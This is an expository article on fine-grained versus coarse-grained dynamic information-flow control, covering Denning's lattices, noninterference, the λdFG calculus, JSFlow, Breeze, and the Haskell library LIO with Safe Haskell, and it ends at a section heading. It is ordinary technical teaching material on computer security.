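# Fine-grained and coarse-grained dynamic information-flow control

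## What the labels mean and where they can be attached

Information-flow control is a computer security technique that restricts what a program may do with data after obtaining it. Ordinary access control decides whether a program may open a file, but does not restrict how the program then uses the contents. A payroll program, for instance, has to read salaries but should not copy them into an email. A system with information-flow control attaches a label to the data, carries the label along as the program computes, and blocks any step that would send the data somewhere it is not allowed to go. Static systems enforce these restrictions by analysing the program's text before it runs, while dynamic systems use a monitor, which is software that checks each relevant operation during the run, just before it takes effect.

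A fine-grained dynamic system gives every value its own label, while a coarse-grained one keeps a single label for everything that a process, thread or other computation can see. Designers of agents built on language models now face the same choice. They can put one label on all the text the model reads or label pieces of data separately.

### Labels and their order

A label is a mark on data that specifies who may learn it. Labels are ordered by a relation written ⊑ and pronounced "can flow to". Data labelled A may go to a place labelled B only if A ⊑ B. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the mathematical structure that any sensible system of labels must have.

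Denning derived the properties of this order from what programs can already do. Every label can flow to itself, since copying a variable onto itself is harmless. If A can flow to B and B can flow to C, then A can flow to C, because banning the direct flow would achieve nothing when a program could move the data through B. If two labels can each flow to the other, they impose the same restrictions, so one is redundant.

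A result that depends on two inputs labelled A and B is given their join, written A ⊔ B, which is the least restrictive label that both A and B can flow to. The join must be at least as restrictive as each of them. Otherwise, a program that may not copy a into c could set b to zero and store a + b in c. It should be no more restrictive than that, because if a and b may each flow to c separately, a program could combine them there anyway. A finite, partially ordered set of labels with a lowest label and a join for every pair is a lattice.

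Denning gives the example of a system holding medical, financial and criminal records, where each label is a set of those categories. Data can flow from one label to another if the second set contains the first, and the join of two labels is their union. Medical data may then flow into a file labelled both medical and financial, but not into one labelled only financial, and financial data may not flow into one labelled only medical. Most of the theory uses a lattice of just two labels, L for public data and H for secret data, where L ⊑ H holds and H ⊑ L does not. Any result that depends on secret data is secret, so L ⊔ H = H.

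Labels can also record how far data can be trusted, a property called integrity. Trusted data may flow to untrusted places, but not the reverse. An administrator's setting can go into a scratch file full of downloaded text, but the downloaded text must stay out of the commands the machine is about to execute. Anything a program computes from both kinds of data is untrusted. Chong points out in the lecture slides *Language-Based Security* that the security condition is the same as for confidentiality, and only the interpretation of the lattice changes. Confidentiality and integrity labels can also be paired in a single lattice, where data may flow from one pair to another if both labels allow it. Public, trusted data is at the bottom of this lattice and may flow anywhere, while secret, untrusted data is at the top.

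Programs sometimes have to move data down the lattice deliberately. A password checker, for example, has to reveal whether a guess was right. Making data less secret in this way is called declassification, and making it more trusted is called endorsement. Both permit flows that ⊑ forbids, and the guarantee described below holds for programs that use neither.

### Two kinds of leak

The plainest way to break the rule is to copy a secret into a public variable. Take this program from Chong's slides, in which `sec` has the fixed label H and `pub` the fixed label L:

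```
sec := pub + 42
pub := pub + 7
pub := sec
pub := 42
```

Constants are public, so the first line moves L data to an H place and the second moves L data to an L place, which are both allowed. The third line would need H ⊑ L, which is false, so the monitor stops the program. The fourth line would have overwritten the secret, but someone could have read `pub` before then, and in any case the monitor checks each operation without taking later ones into account.

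A program can also leak without copying anything secret. The next one adapts an example from Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*. Suppose `sec` is either 0 or 1, and read `skip` as "do nothing":

```
pub := 1
if sec = 0
  then pub := 0
  else skip
```

Each assignment stores a constant, and constants are public, yet `pub` equals `sec` after an unmonitored run. The choice of branch carries the information from `sec` to `pub`. This is an implicit flow. It also occurs when the program takes the `else` branch and does nothing, because the 1 that remains in `pub` reveals `sec` just as a 0 would have.

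To catch such flows, a monitor has to track which data determined that the current line would run. Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer designed in the early 1970s, did this by labeling the program counter, which holds the machine's place in the code. In Denning's description, the machine enters a conditional by saving the program-counter label on a stack and replacing it with the join of that label and the condition's label. It restores the saved label when it leaves the conditional. Before any assignment, it joins the program-counter label with the data's label and checks that the result can flow to the destination.

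In the program above, the program-counter label starts at L. The condition `sec = 0` has label H, so inside both branches the program-counter label is L ⊔ H = H. The assignment `pub := 0` now requires H ⊔ L ⊑ L, which fails, and the monitor stops the run. If `sec` is 1 the program takes the other branch, no assignment takes place, and the run finishes with `pub` still at 1. Fenton proved that, so long as the labels of variables are fixed, checking the assignments that do happen is enough and the monitor can ignore the branch not taken. (The proof breaks down once labels can change during a run.)

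### Noninterference, and what happens when a check fails

There is something odd about that last example. With `sec` at 0 the run stops, and with `sec` at 1 it finishes, so anyone who can see whether the program finished learns the secret after all. The standard guarantee for dynamic systems tolerates this. It is termination-insensitive noninterference, and in words it promises that changing the secret inputs changes no public output of runs that finish. Formally, write σ₁ ≈ σ₂ when two memories agree on everything labelled L, and ⟨c, σ⟩ ⇓ σ′ when program c, started in memory σ, finishes in memory σ′. Then c satisfies the guarantee if:

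> for all σ₁, σ₂, σ₁′ and σ₂′, if σ₁ ≈ σ₂ and ⟨c, σ₁⟩ ⇓ σ₁′ and ⟨c, σ₂⟩ ⇓ σ₂′, then σ₁′ ≈ σ₂′.

Without a monitor, the branching program fails this test, because two runs whose initial memories differ only in `sec` finish with different values of `pub`. Under Fenton's check, one of the two runs never finishes, so there is no pair of final memories to compare and the condition holds.

The severity of the remaining leak depends partly on what the monitor does when a check fails. The simplest response is to halt the program. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (Vassena, Russo and colleagues, 2018) uses small formal languages for its proofs. Their rules define every permitted step and include none for a leaking one, so a leaking program gets stuck. A monitor can instead abort only the offending operation and let the program continue, but Denning had already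 recognized that a program holding a secret number x could then deliberately cause exactly x violations, letting the program's owner read x from the log of aborted operations. Leaving violations out of the log prevents this but makes legitimate programs harder to debug.

Halting the whole program, however, is awkward for a web application with many users, for example. In *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, Stefan, Russo and colleagues present LIO, a Haskell library in which a failed check raises an exception. The operation is still blocked, but the program can catch the exception and continue. This requires some care because whether a check fails may depend on a secret.

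A monitor can also err in the other direction, by stopping a run that would have leaked nothing. If the third line of the branching program is changed to `pub := 1`, the assignment alters nothing, whatever the value of `sec`, but the check still fails. Some of these errors are unavoidable. Denning and Denning show that no procedure can decide in general whether any run of a program will produce a forbidden flow, since it would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. They also report a result by Jones and Lipton that no mechanism can reject exactly the insecure runs. So any safe monitor will stop some harmless programs. Researchers call one system more permissive than another if it lets more harmless programs through, and permissiveness is where fine-grained and coarse-grained systems have seemed to differ.

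### Processes and values

Both designs existed in the 1970s. Denning's survey includes two systems, one from MITRE and one from Case Western Reserve University, that gave each process a single label P. The process could read an object labelled A only if A ⊑ P, and write to an object labelled B only if P ⊑ B. Every flow through the process, including implicit flows, therefore satisfied A ⊑ P ⊑ B, and the system never had to examine the program's code. Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor instead let the process label rise, keeping it at the join of the labels of everything the process had read, and never lowered it. In Fenton's machine, by contrast, the program-counter label includes only the data that decided which branch to run, and it comes back down when the branch ends.

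Operating-system researchers took up the process label again in the 2000s. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, by Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, describes a prototype whose kernel enforces labels that control which processes may communicate. HiStar and Flume followed with the same granularity. It suits an operating system because the kernel handles processes, files and messages and does not ordinarily see a program's individual variables. Chong pictures such a process as a container with a high-water mark. Once a secret number enters a container of public ones, the system treats all of them as secret.

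Programming language designers have access to the variables, and most have labelled values. *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) did this for a JavaScript-like language, with a run-time check for implicit flows, and JSFlow later did it for JavaScript itself. LIO is also a language-level system, but it uses a single label, as the operating systems do, and lets the programmer wrap particular values in their own labels.

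Vassena and colleagues prove that coarse-grained systems are not strictly less permissive than fine-grained ones, by translating programs in each direction between a fine-grained language and a coarse-grained one. They report that researchers had believed otherwise for decades. The belief was plausible because a single label holds less information than many, so a system that relies on one must assume the worst more often. Denning and Denning wrote in 1977 that under process-level control every input must be able to flow to every output, even if some outputs depend on only a few of the inputs. In practice, the process label tends to creep upwards until the process can do nothing useful.

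### A program to try on both

A very small program can make the old belief look compelling. It has a secret input `s`, which is true, and a public input `p`, which is false. It also has a public reference `r`, a memory cell that the program can overwrite and whose label is fixed at L.

```
inputs:  s = true  (H),  p = false  (L)

t := not s
r := p
```

The first step negates the secret `s` and stores the result in `t`, which the program never uses again. The second step writes the public input to the public reference `r`. An attacker who then reads `r` finds false whether `s` is true or false, so the write reveals nothing about `s`. The program satisfies noninterference even without a monitor, so a monitor that stopped it would not make it more secure.

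By the time of the write, though, the program has read a secret. Any monitor has to compare some label with the L on `r`, and the choice of label determines whether the write goes ahead.

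## Labelling every value

A fine-grained monitor compares the L on `r` with the label of `p`, because `p` is the value the program is writing. The secret the program read one line earlier is in a separate value with a different label, so the write should go ahead. Whether a monitor this lenient still catches every leak depends on its exact rules. Vassena and colleagues give these rules for the fine-grained calculus λdFG, a small functional language. It follows Austin and Flanagan's language and adds a type system, more kinds of data and operations for inspecting labels.

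### How labels spread through a computation

The notation r@ℓ means the raw value r with label ℓ, so `true@H` is a secret boolean. Each part of a compound value also has its own label. In `(true@H, false@L)@L`, the pair itself and its second component are public, but its first component is secret.

An expression runs under a program-counter label, pc, and in an environment θ, which maps each variable to a labelled value. The contents of references are in a store Σ, which has a separate memory for each label. In symbols,

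> θ, pc ⊢ ⟨Σ, e⟩ ⇓ ⟨Σ′, v⟩

means that expression e, started with store Σ, finishes with the labelled value v and the store Σ′. The first few rules only pass the store along, so the notation here omits it:

```
constant      θ, pc ⊢ c ⇓ c@pc

variable      if    θ(x) = r@ℓ
              then  θ, pc ⊢ x ⇓ r@(ℓ ⊔ pc)

case          if    θ, pc ⊢ e ⇓ inl(v₁)@ℓ
              and   θ[x ↦ v₁], pc ⊔ ℓ ⊢ e₁ ⇓ v
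              then  θ, pc ⊢ case(e, x.e₁, x.e₂) ⇓ v

application   if    θ, pc ⊢ e₁ ⇓ (x.e, θ′)@ℓ
              and   θ, pc ⊢ e₂ ⇓ v₂
              and   θ′[x ↦ v₂], pc ⊔ ℓ ⊢ e ⇓ v
              then  θ, pc ⊢ e₁ e₂ ⇓ v
```

A constant takes the program-counter label, pc. When the program looks up a variable, it joins the value's own label with pc, so a public value looked up inside a secret branch is labelled secret.

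Case analysis inspects a value tagged either `inl` (left) or `inr` (right) and runs the matching branch, with x standing for the value inside the tag. The rule above is for `inl`, and a similar rule runs e₂ for `inr`. Booleans are the simplest example, with `true` tagged left and `false` tagged right, so `if` is a kind of case analysis. The branch runs under pc ⊔ ℓ, as in Fenton's machine, but the nesting of the rules restores pc afterwards, so no stack is needed.

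In the application rule, (x.e, θ′) is a function with parameter x and body e, together with the environment θ′ in which the program created it. The rule joins the function's label to the program-counter label while the body runs, because calling a function chosen using a secret is a way of branching on that secret. The argument's label does not affect the program-counter label. If `y` is secret, `(λx.()) y` returns the public value `()@L`, because the function ignores its argument and always returns the empty value.

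All these rules maintain an invariant, which is that a result is never less sensitive than the program-counter label:

> if θ, pc ⊢ ⟨Σ, e⟩ ⇓ ⟨Σ′, r@ℓ⟩, then pc ⊑ ℓ.

The proof goes through the rules one at a time. Constants get pc itself, variables get a join that includes it, and branches and function bodies run under a label at least as high. (The calculus also has an operation called `taint`, which raises pc on purpose for part of a program, and its rule preserves the invariant too.)

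The invariant makes it safe to lower pc again after a branch. For example, `r := (if s then true else false)` copies `s` into `r`. The write happens after the branch, when pc is back at L, so a monitor that checked only pc would miss the leak. But the branch produced its constant while pc was H, so the value that reaches the write is `true@H` or `false@H`.

### The two checks on a write

A reference has two labels. The first is fixed when the program creates the reference. It identifies the memory that holds the cell, and so limits how sensitive the cell's contents may be. The second belongs to the reference as a value and records how sensitive the choice of that reference was. The notation `n_ℓ@ℓ′` denotes a reference with label ℓ′ to cell n of the ℓ memory. The two labels are independent, so `0_L@H` is a valid value. It refers to a public cell that the program chose based on a secret.

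```
new     if    θ, pc ⊢ ⟨Σ, e⟩ ⇓ ⟨Σ′, r@ℓ⟩
        then  new(e) puts r in the next free cell n of the ℓ memory
              and returns n_ℓ@pc

read    if    θ, pc ⊢ ⟨Σ, e⟩ ⇓ ⟨Σ′, n_ℓ@ℓ′⟩
        and   cell n of the ℓ memory holds r
        then  !e returns r@(ℓ ⊔ ℓ′)

write   if    θ, pc ⊢ ⟨Σ, e₁⟩ ⇓ ⟨Σ′, n_ℓ@ℓ₁⟩    and  ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ
        and   θ, pc ⊢ ⟨Σ′, e₂⟩ ⇓ ⟨Σ″, r@ℓ₂⟩     and  ℓ₂ ⊑ ℓ
        then  e₁ := e₂ puts r in cell n of the ℓ memory
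              and returns ()@pc
```

A new reference gets the label of its first contents. That label is at least pc by the invariant, so a program in a secret branch can create only secret references. The value returned by a read gets the join of the cell's label and the reference's own label, because it depends on both what was in the cell and which cell the program chose.

The write rule checks the contents with ℓ₂ ⊑ ℓ, which prevents explicit flows such as `r := s`. It also checks the choice of reference with ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ, which prevents implicit flows. For example, if `q` is a second public reference, the program `(if s then r else q) := p` passes the contents check because it puts a public value in a public cell, but anyone who sees which cell changed learns `s`. The rule needs no separate check on the program-counter label because the invariant already gives pc ⊑ ℓ₁, which together with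 ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ ensures that pc ⊑ ℓ.

The running program can now go through the rules. Variables in λdFG never change, so its first line becomes a definition:

```
let t = not s in r := p
```

This is shorthand for `(λt. r := p) (not s)`, a function applied to an argument. At the start, `pc` is `L`, `s` is `true@H`, `p` is `false@L` and `r` is `0_L@L`.

1. The function `λt. r := p` gets the label L from pc.
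2. The argument `not s` stands for `if s then false else true`. The condition has label H, so the branch runs under L ⊔ H = H and returns `false@H`.
3. The function body runs under L ⊔ L = L, with `t` standing for `false@H`. The label on `t` is H but, as with any argument, it does not affect pc.
4. In `r := p`, the reference has label L and the contents have label L. Both checks require L ⊑ L, and the write goes ahead.

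If `s` is false instead, `t` is `true@H` and nothing else changes.

In `if s then r := true else ()`, the branch runs under H when `s` is true. Looking up `r` gives `0_L@H`, and the first check requires H ⊑ L, which doesn't hold, so no rule applies and the run stops at the write. The second check would also have failed, because the constant `true` gets the label H. When `s` is false, the program returns `()@H` and leaves `r` unchanged. The table compares these writes, each in a program that starts with pc at L.

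| Program | Label of the reference (ℓ₁) | Label of the contents (ℓ₂) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `r := p` | L | L | the write goes ahead |
| `r := s` | L | H | the contents check fails |
| `(if s then r else q) := p` | H | L | the reference check fails |
| `if s then r := true else ()`, with `s` true | H | H | both checks fail |

### References whose labels change

Fixed labels make the monitor stop some harmless programs. A program might create a reference with public contents, overwrite them with a secret and then read the secret back. The monitor blocks the overwrite because the cell is in public memory. If it instead raised the cell's label to H, the later read would return a secret value and nothing would leak. References in Austin and Flanagan's original language can change label in this way, and Vassena and colleagues add them to λdFG as a second kind of reference.

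Letting labels change freely is unsafe, however, and this is where Fenton's proof breaks down. Hedin, Bello and Sabelfeld (2016), in *Information-flow security for JavaScript and its APIs*, give an example along these lines, where `sec` is 0 or 1:

```
pub := 1
tmp := 0
if sec = 1 then tmp := 1
if tmp ≠ 1 then pub := 0
```

If `sec` is 1, the third line raises the label of `tmp` to H. The last line then does nothing, and `pub` is still a public 1. If `sec` is 0, the third line does nothing, so `tmp` is still public and the last line is allowed to set `pub` to a public 0. Either way, `pub` ends up equal to `sec`, with the label L. The value of `sec` leaks through the label of `tmp`, which rises only when `sec` is 1.

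Austin and Flanagan's remedy is the no-sensitive-upgrade check. When control flow depends on a secret, a program may not write to a reference whose current label is public. In the example, the run with `sec` set to 1 stops at `tmp := 1`. When control flow doesn't depend on a secret, a label may still change in either direction, for example from H to L when public data overwrites a secret. The check also stops programs that would never have used `tmp` again. Austin and Flanagan's follow-up, *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2009), allows such a write but marks the cell as partially leaked, and the monitor intervenes only if the program later branches on that cell.

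### Why the rules are enough

The proof that λdFG satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference extends the relation ≈ from memories to values. Two labelled values are equivalent if both are public and their contents match, or if both are secret, whatever they contain. The theorem then covers results as well as memory:

> If Σ₁ ≈ Σ₂ and θ₁ ≈ θ₂, and θ₁, pc ⊢ ⟨Σ₁, e⟩ ⇓ ⟨Σ₁′, v₁⟩ and θ₂, pc ⊢ ⟨Σ₂, e⟩ ⇓ ⟨Σ₂′, v₂⟩, then Σ₁′ ≈ Σ₂′ and v₁ ≈ v₂.

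Vassena and colleagues first show that a single run under pc = H leaves public memory unchanged. Only `new` and writes change the store. By the invariant, new cells go in secret memory, and the write rule requires pc ⊑ ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ, so writes change only secret cells.

The next case is two runs under H, possibly of completely different expressions, as happens when a secret sends one run into the `then` branch and the other into the `else` branch. The proof compares only the runs' initial and final memories and their results, because the steps in between may have nothing in common. Neither run has changed public memory, so Σ₁′ ≈ Σ₁ ≈ Σ₂ ≈ Σ₂′. By the invariant, both results are secret, which makes them equivalent.

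The remaining case is two runs under pc = L. Both execute the same expression on equivalent inputs, and equivalent public conditions are equal, so the runs apply the same rules in the same order as long as every condition is public. They can begin to apply different rules only at a secret condition or a call to a secret function, where pc rises to H and the previous argument applies until the branch ends.

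Keeping a separate memory for each label simplifies the proof. When a secret branch creates a reference, it uses a cell in secret memory and doesn't change the addresses of public cells. References with changeable labels have to share one memory, where an extra secret cell in one run shifts the address of every public cell created afterwards, so the proof matches the public cells of the two runs one to one instead of requiring equal addresses.

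### Labels as information

A program that can inspect labels can avoid some failures, for instance by checking a value's label before trying to write it somewhere public. In λdFG, `labelOf(e)` returns the label of a value, `getLabel` returns the program-counter label, and `⊑?` compares two labels. These operations need care because a label can itself carry a secret. Add a third label T, for top secret, with H ⊑ T, and let `x` be `()@H` and `y` be `()@T`:

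```
labelOf(if s then x else y)
```

Both variables contain the same empty value, so their contents reveal nothing. But the label is H if `s` is true and T if `s` is false. If `labelOf` returned the label as public data, the program could compare it with H and write the result to `r`.

Every value in the calculus has a label, so the answer must have one too, and Vassena and colleagues protect each label with itself. The expression returns `H@H` or `T@T`, and comparing that with H gives `true@H` or `false@T`, neither of which can go into `r`. For the same reason, `getLabel` returns `pc@pc`. A label is enough to protect itself because it already includes everything that influenced the choice of branch. Anyone who may read the answer H or T may also read `s`, so they learn nothing new. Coarse-grained languages had used this scheme before, but Vassena and colleagues describe it as new for a fine-grained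 one.

### JSFlow and Breeze

JSFlow is an interpreter for the full JavaScript language that labels every value. Hedin and colleagues wrote it in JavaScript and run it as a Firefox extension, where its labels are sets of web origins. It keeps a program-counter label and applies the no-sensitive-upgrade check, much as in the calculus, but JavaScript has more ways to leak information. Programs can add properties to an object as they run, so `if (h) {o.q = 0;}` leaks `h` through the existence of `q`. JSFlow therefore labels the existence of each property and the structure of each object. It also has labels for exceptions and early `return` statements, because they determine whether later code runs. Programmers can keep the no-sensitive-upgrade check from stopping a harmless script by adding an upgrade instruction, which raises a variable's label before the secret branch begins.

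Hedin and colleagues used the extension to follow what loan-calculator websites did with the figures users typed in. Some kept the figures in the browser, some sent them only to their own servers, and others sent them to third parties.

Breeze is a new language designed for programs, such as servers, that have to keep running. In *All Your IFCException Are Belong To Us*, Hriţcu, Greenberg and colleagues (2013) point out that fine-grained labels expose a program to attack when every violation is fatal. In their example, a server receives a pair of numbers on a public channel and sends back the larger. An attacker sends a pair that is labelled public but contains secret numbers. The channel accepts the pair because it checks only the outer label, and the server crashes when it tries to send the larger number, which is secret.

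To recover, the server must be able to detect that a check failed, and a failed check reveals something about a label. Breeze therefore treats labels as public and keeps secrets out of them. The program-counter label does not drop automatically after a secret branch. To lower it, the programmer has to put the branch in a bracket and choose the result's label before the program reads the secret. In `T[if s then x else y]` the result has label T whichever branch runs. With H in place of T, the bracket would fail when `s` is false, and the failure must not reveal that `s` is false. The bracket therefore returns an error value labelled H, which Hriţcu and colleagues call a not-a-value, and the program continues.

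Breeze's developers expected bracket labels to be hard to predict, but found that they were not a problem in application code. Error values, called not-a-values, caused more trouble. In Breeze's standard library, a reference is a channel that should always contain exactly one value, and an assignment empties the channel and refills it. When the new value had the wrong label, the refill produced a not-a-value that the code ignored. The channel stayed empty, and a later read failed with a cryptic error that did not mention the label.

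## Labelling the whole computation in LIO

JSFlow and Breeze can label every value because their developers control how the language runs. A library for an existing language doesn't have that control. A Haskell library, for example, cannot make the runtime system attach labels to the numbers, strings and functions it creates. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in Haskell* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2011) therefore borrows a method from operating systems. Its library, LIO, keeps one label for the whole computation and raises it whenever the computation reads something more sensitive. In the later journal version, Stefan and colleagues trace the idea from ADEPT-50, a system of the late 1960s, to Asbestos, HiStar and Flume.

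LIO's motivating case was a website for reviewing conference papers, whose users can add plugins such as a chat window or a PDF viewer. LIO lets these plugins use files and memory cells, but only through operations that check labels first. Plugins restricted to pure computation couldn't use files or memory cells at all, and a malicious plugin with access to Haskell's ordinary input and output could send a confidential review to anyone.

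### One label and six operations

Haskell separates pure code, which only computes a result, from actions, which can also change memory, read files or use the network. A monad is a type of action together with a way to run one action and pass its result to the next. LIO defines its own monad and lets untrusted code run only actions of that type, so every side effect must go through the library.

The monad carries the current label along with the program's data. According to the library's documentation on Hackage, the Haskell package archive, this label protects every value in scope that has no label of its own, including constants and function arguments, and it limits where the computation may write. It is also called the floating label because it rises as the computation reads data.

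A programmer can also wrap a value in a label of its own. The result is a labelled value, which the program can store and pass around unopened. These are the main operations, with `cur` for the current label:

```
label ℓ v          requires cur ⊑ ℓ
                   returns v wrapped in the label ℓ

unlabel w          for w wrapped in the label ℓ
                   raises cur to cur ⊔ ℓ and returns the value inside

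labelOf w          for w wrapped in the label ℓ
                   returns ℓ and leaves cur alone

newLIORef ℓ v      requires cur ⊑ ℓ
                   returns a new reference, labelled ℓ, that contains v

readLIORef r       for r labelled ℓ
                   raises cur to cur ⊔ ℓ and returns the contents

writeLIORef r v    for r labelled ℓ, requires cur ⊑ ℓ
                   replaces the contents with v
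```

(The full rules also enforce clearance, an upper bound on the current label.)

`unlabel` returns an unwrapped value, so it raises the current label to protect that value from then on. The check in `label` stops a program from undoing this protection. Without the check, a computation at H could take a secret it had opened, wrap it again with the public label L and send it anywhere.

Reads and writes of references follow the same pattern, as do LIO's file operations. With integrity labels, the rules stop a computation that has read untrusted text from writing to places reserved for trusted data.

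LIO's write rule has one check, while λdFG's has two. In λdFG, the reference and the new contents have separate labels, and the monitor compares each with the cell's label. In LIO, the reference, the contents and the decision to write all come from the same scope, so the current label covers all three.

A label can itself carry a secret, so `labelOf` could leak information if labels were unprotected. λdFG protects each label with itself, whereas LIO protects the labels of labelled values with the current label. A program has to name the label when it calls `label`, so the choice can depend only on data that the current label already covers. Code in the same scope can therefore inspect the label without learning anything more sensitive. This lets a program check how opening a value would change the current label before opening it.

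### Branching on a secret

A fine-grained monitor has to raise its program-counter label at each branch and restore it afterwards. LIO has no rule for branches at all. To see why it doesn't need one, take the earlier program that leaked `sec` through an `if`, and suppose that `sec` is now a labelled value and `pub` a public reference:

```
writeLIORef pub 1
if sec == 0
  then writeLIORef pub 0
  else return ()
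```

This doesn't compile. `sec` is a labelled integer, which is a different type from an integer, so the program can't compare it with 0. The programmer has to open it first:

```
writeLIORef pub 1
s <- unlabel sec
if s == 0
  then writeLIORef pub 0
  else return ()
```

The second line opens `sec`, names the result `s`, and raises the current label to H before the program reaches the `if`. Both branches and everything after them then run under H. If `sec` is 0, the write fails because it requires H ⊑ L. If `sec` is 1, the program attempts no write, so `pub` is still 1 in both cases.

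If the program catches the exception from the failed check, the handler also runs under H, so it can't record the failure in a public location.

Vassena and colleagues explain that LIO doesn't need to monitor the `if` itself, because choosing between two actions is pure computation, which cannot write to anything. The chosen action can leak a secret only when it runs, and LIO checks the label then. Pure functions can therefore branch on opened secrets without any label tracking inside them.

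The disadvantage is that the current label stays at H after the branch ends. Unlike Fenton's program-counter label, it can't come back down, because it also protects the data in scope, which still includes `s`.

### The harmless write fails

The two-line program that the fine-grained monitor allowed looks like this in LIO:

```
s' <- unlabel s
let t = not s'
writeLIORef r p
```

At the start, the current label is L. The secret input `s` is `True` wrapped in the label H, the public input `p` is a plain `False`, and the reference `r` has label L.

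1. `unlabel s` raises the current label to L ⊔ H = H and returns `True`.
2. The definition of `t` is pure, so the current label stays at H.
3. `writeLIORef r p` requires H ⊑ L, which is false. LIO raises an exception, and `r` keeps its old contents.

The public input `p` has no label of its own, so once the current label is H, LIO treats it as secret along with everything else in scope. Wrapping `p` in the label L wouldn't help, because LIO checks the label of the computation that performs the write. The check also fails when `s` is false.

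Haskell computes a value only when something needs it. Nothing needs `t`, so the program never performs the negation or examines the secret. The current label still rises, because `unlabel` makes the secret available to all the code that follows.

The order of the steps now matters. If the write comes before `unlabel`, the current label is still L and the write succeeds. A fine-grained monitor allows both orders:

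| Program | λdFG | LIO |
|---|---|---|
| `r := p`, then `t := not s` | the write goes ahead | the write goes ahead |
| `t := not s`, then `r := p` | the write goes ahead | the check fails |
| `r := s` | the check fails | the check fails |
| `if s then r := true else ()`, with `s` true | the check fails | the check fails |

Only the second row differs. Moving the write is easy here, but a server that handles one request after another can't do all its public writes before it reads its first secret. LIO's other remedy is `toLabeled`, which runs the sensitive step in a separate scope and restores the current label afterwards.

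### Alice's and Bob's papers

The same problem occurs in λChair, a conference-review website that Stefan and colleagues built with LIO. Suppose its database contains two papers, one by Alice and one by Bob, neither of whom is on the programme committee. Alice's paper is labelled A and Bob's is labelled B, and neither label can flow to the other. When Alice asks for a list of her papers, a request handler fetches them and writes the web page. Her browser is also labelled A, so the handler can send her the page only if its current label can flow to A.

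The database function `fetchPapers` returns both papers as labelled values. If the handler opens them one after the other, its current label rises twice:

| Step | Current label | Can the handler answer Alice? |
|---|---|---|
| fetch the labelled papers | public | yes |
| open Alice's paper | A | yes |
| open Bob's paper | A ⊔ B | no |

The handler might be written to discard Bob's paper and send Alice only her own. LIO can't detect this, because after the third step it treats any text the handler produces as possibly dependent on either paper. Nothing leaks, but Alice gets no answer. This is a case of label creep, in which the current label rises until the computation can no longer do its job.

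The repair is to check each paper's label before opening it. In slightly simplified form:

```
papersFor browser = do
  papers <- fetchPapers
  let readable = filter (\p -> labelOf p ⊑ browser) papers
  mapM unlabel readable
```

Here `browser` is the label of the user's browser. The `filter` line keeps the papers whose labels can flow to `browser`, and the last line opens them. For Alice, her own paper passes because A ⊑ A, but Bob's is filtered out because B ⋢ A. Bob's paper stays closed, so the current label rises only to A and the handler can reply.

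The repair works for any number of papers. If two labels can each flow to `browser`, so can their join, because the join is the least label that both can flow to. Opening another paper that passed the test therefore cannot raise the current label above the browser's.

This function needs no special trust. If a programmer left out the filter, the handler would open Bob's paper and then fail to reply, but Alice still wouldn't see the paper. Stefan and colleagues point out that without labelled values, the filtering would have to happen in the database layer, which the site has to trust.

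Even with labelled values, the handler can count the papers in the list and read their labels without opening any of them. Stefan and colleagues accept that the number of papers in the database is public. That is reasonable for a conference, but an application that must keep a record's existence secret would need a different design.

### Mostly coarse-grained

Stefan and colleagues call LIO "mostly coarse-grained" because one label covers most of the values in scope, but the programmer can still give particular values their own labels. For example, λChair needs a label on each paper, but not on each number, string and constant in the code that formats the page. In a fine-grained language, all of those have labels, and the language's designer has to choose a label for constants.

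In λdFG, a program can use a secret boolean directly in an `if`, and the monitor adjusts the labels automatically. In LIO, the programmer must first call `unlabel` on a labelled boolean, so the code shows where the current label may rise. LIO programmers write fewer labels but have to think about when to unlabel each value.

Laminar, an earlier system for Java, also combined the two approaches. Programmers put code that handles labelled data inside security regions, each with a fixed label. Code has to create another region to read data more sensitive than its current region allows. LIO's current label can rise during a computation, so a program can read more sensitive data without first creating a new region.

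### Keeping untrusted code inside the library

LIO's guarantee depends on two restrictions. Untrusted code must not run ordinary Haskell actions, which don't check labels, and it must not extract the contents of a labelled value except through `unlabel`. Haskell code uses a type's constructors to build values and take them apart. The library hides the constructors that would let untrusted code bypass either restriction.

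Ordinary Haskell code can bypass such barriers, as Terei, Mazières and colleagues describe in *Safe Haskell* (2012). For example, the function `unsafePerformIO` runs an action and presents the result as pure. A plugin could use it to send an opened secret over the network from a function that appears to do only arithmetic. LIO would not check any labels, because the action would not pass through its monad. Template Haskell, which generates code during compilation, can also access constructors that a module has hidden.

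Safe Haskell, an extension to the main Haskell compiler, GHC, closes these loopholes by sorting modules into three classes:

- **Safe** modules use only a restricted part of the language and import only trusted modules. The compiler checks both conditions.
- **Trustworthy** modules may use unsafe features internally, but their authors vouch that other code can't misuse what they export.
- **Unsafe** modules are off limits to Safe ones.

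LIO's developers put the hidden constructors in a module marked Unsafe and the public operations in modules marked Trustworthy. The site's operator compiles plugins as Safe, so they can import the operations but not the constructors. Plugins can still use existing code from Hackage, where Stefan and colleagues count roughly 12,500 modules that are safe to use in LIO.

But even a malicious author can mark a module Trustworthy. The package page on Stackage, another Haskell package site, therefore warns users to compile untrusted code with the setting `-fpackage-trust`. The compiler then accepts a Trustworthy module only if the person compiling the program has chosen to trust its package. GHC's *Safe Haskell* guide adds that these checks do not make compilation itself safe, since source code can cause other programs to run during compilation. A site that compiles plugins from strangers needs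 separate protection at that stage.

The original security proofs did not cover these barriers. Stefan and colleagues proved noninterference for a small formal language that models LIO. They checked part of the proof by computer, but that part leaves out references and failed label checks. In *Dynamic IFC Theorems for Free!* (2020), Algehed, Bernardy and Hriţcu object that such proofs do not cover how a library keeps its types hidden. They wrote a version of LIO in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs, and derived noninterference from a general theorem that code using a hidden type cannot observe how the type is implemented. Their proof is about a tenth as long as the earlier computer-checked one and also covers recovery from exceptions. It applies only to the Agda version, so users of the Haskell library still have to trust GHC and the modules that LIO's developers marked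 Trustworthy.

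## Keeping the current label from rising too far

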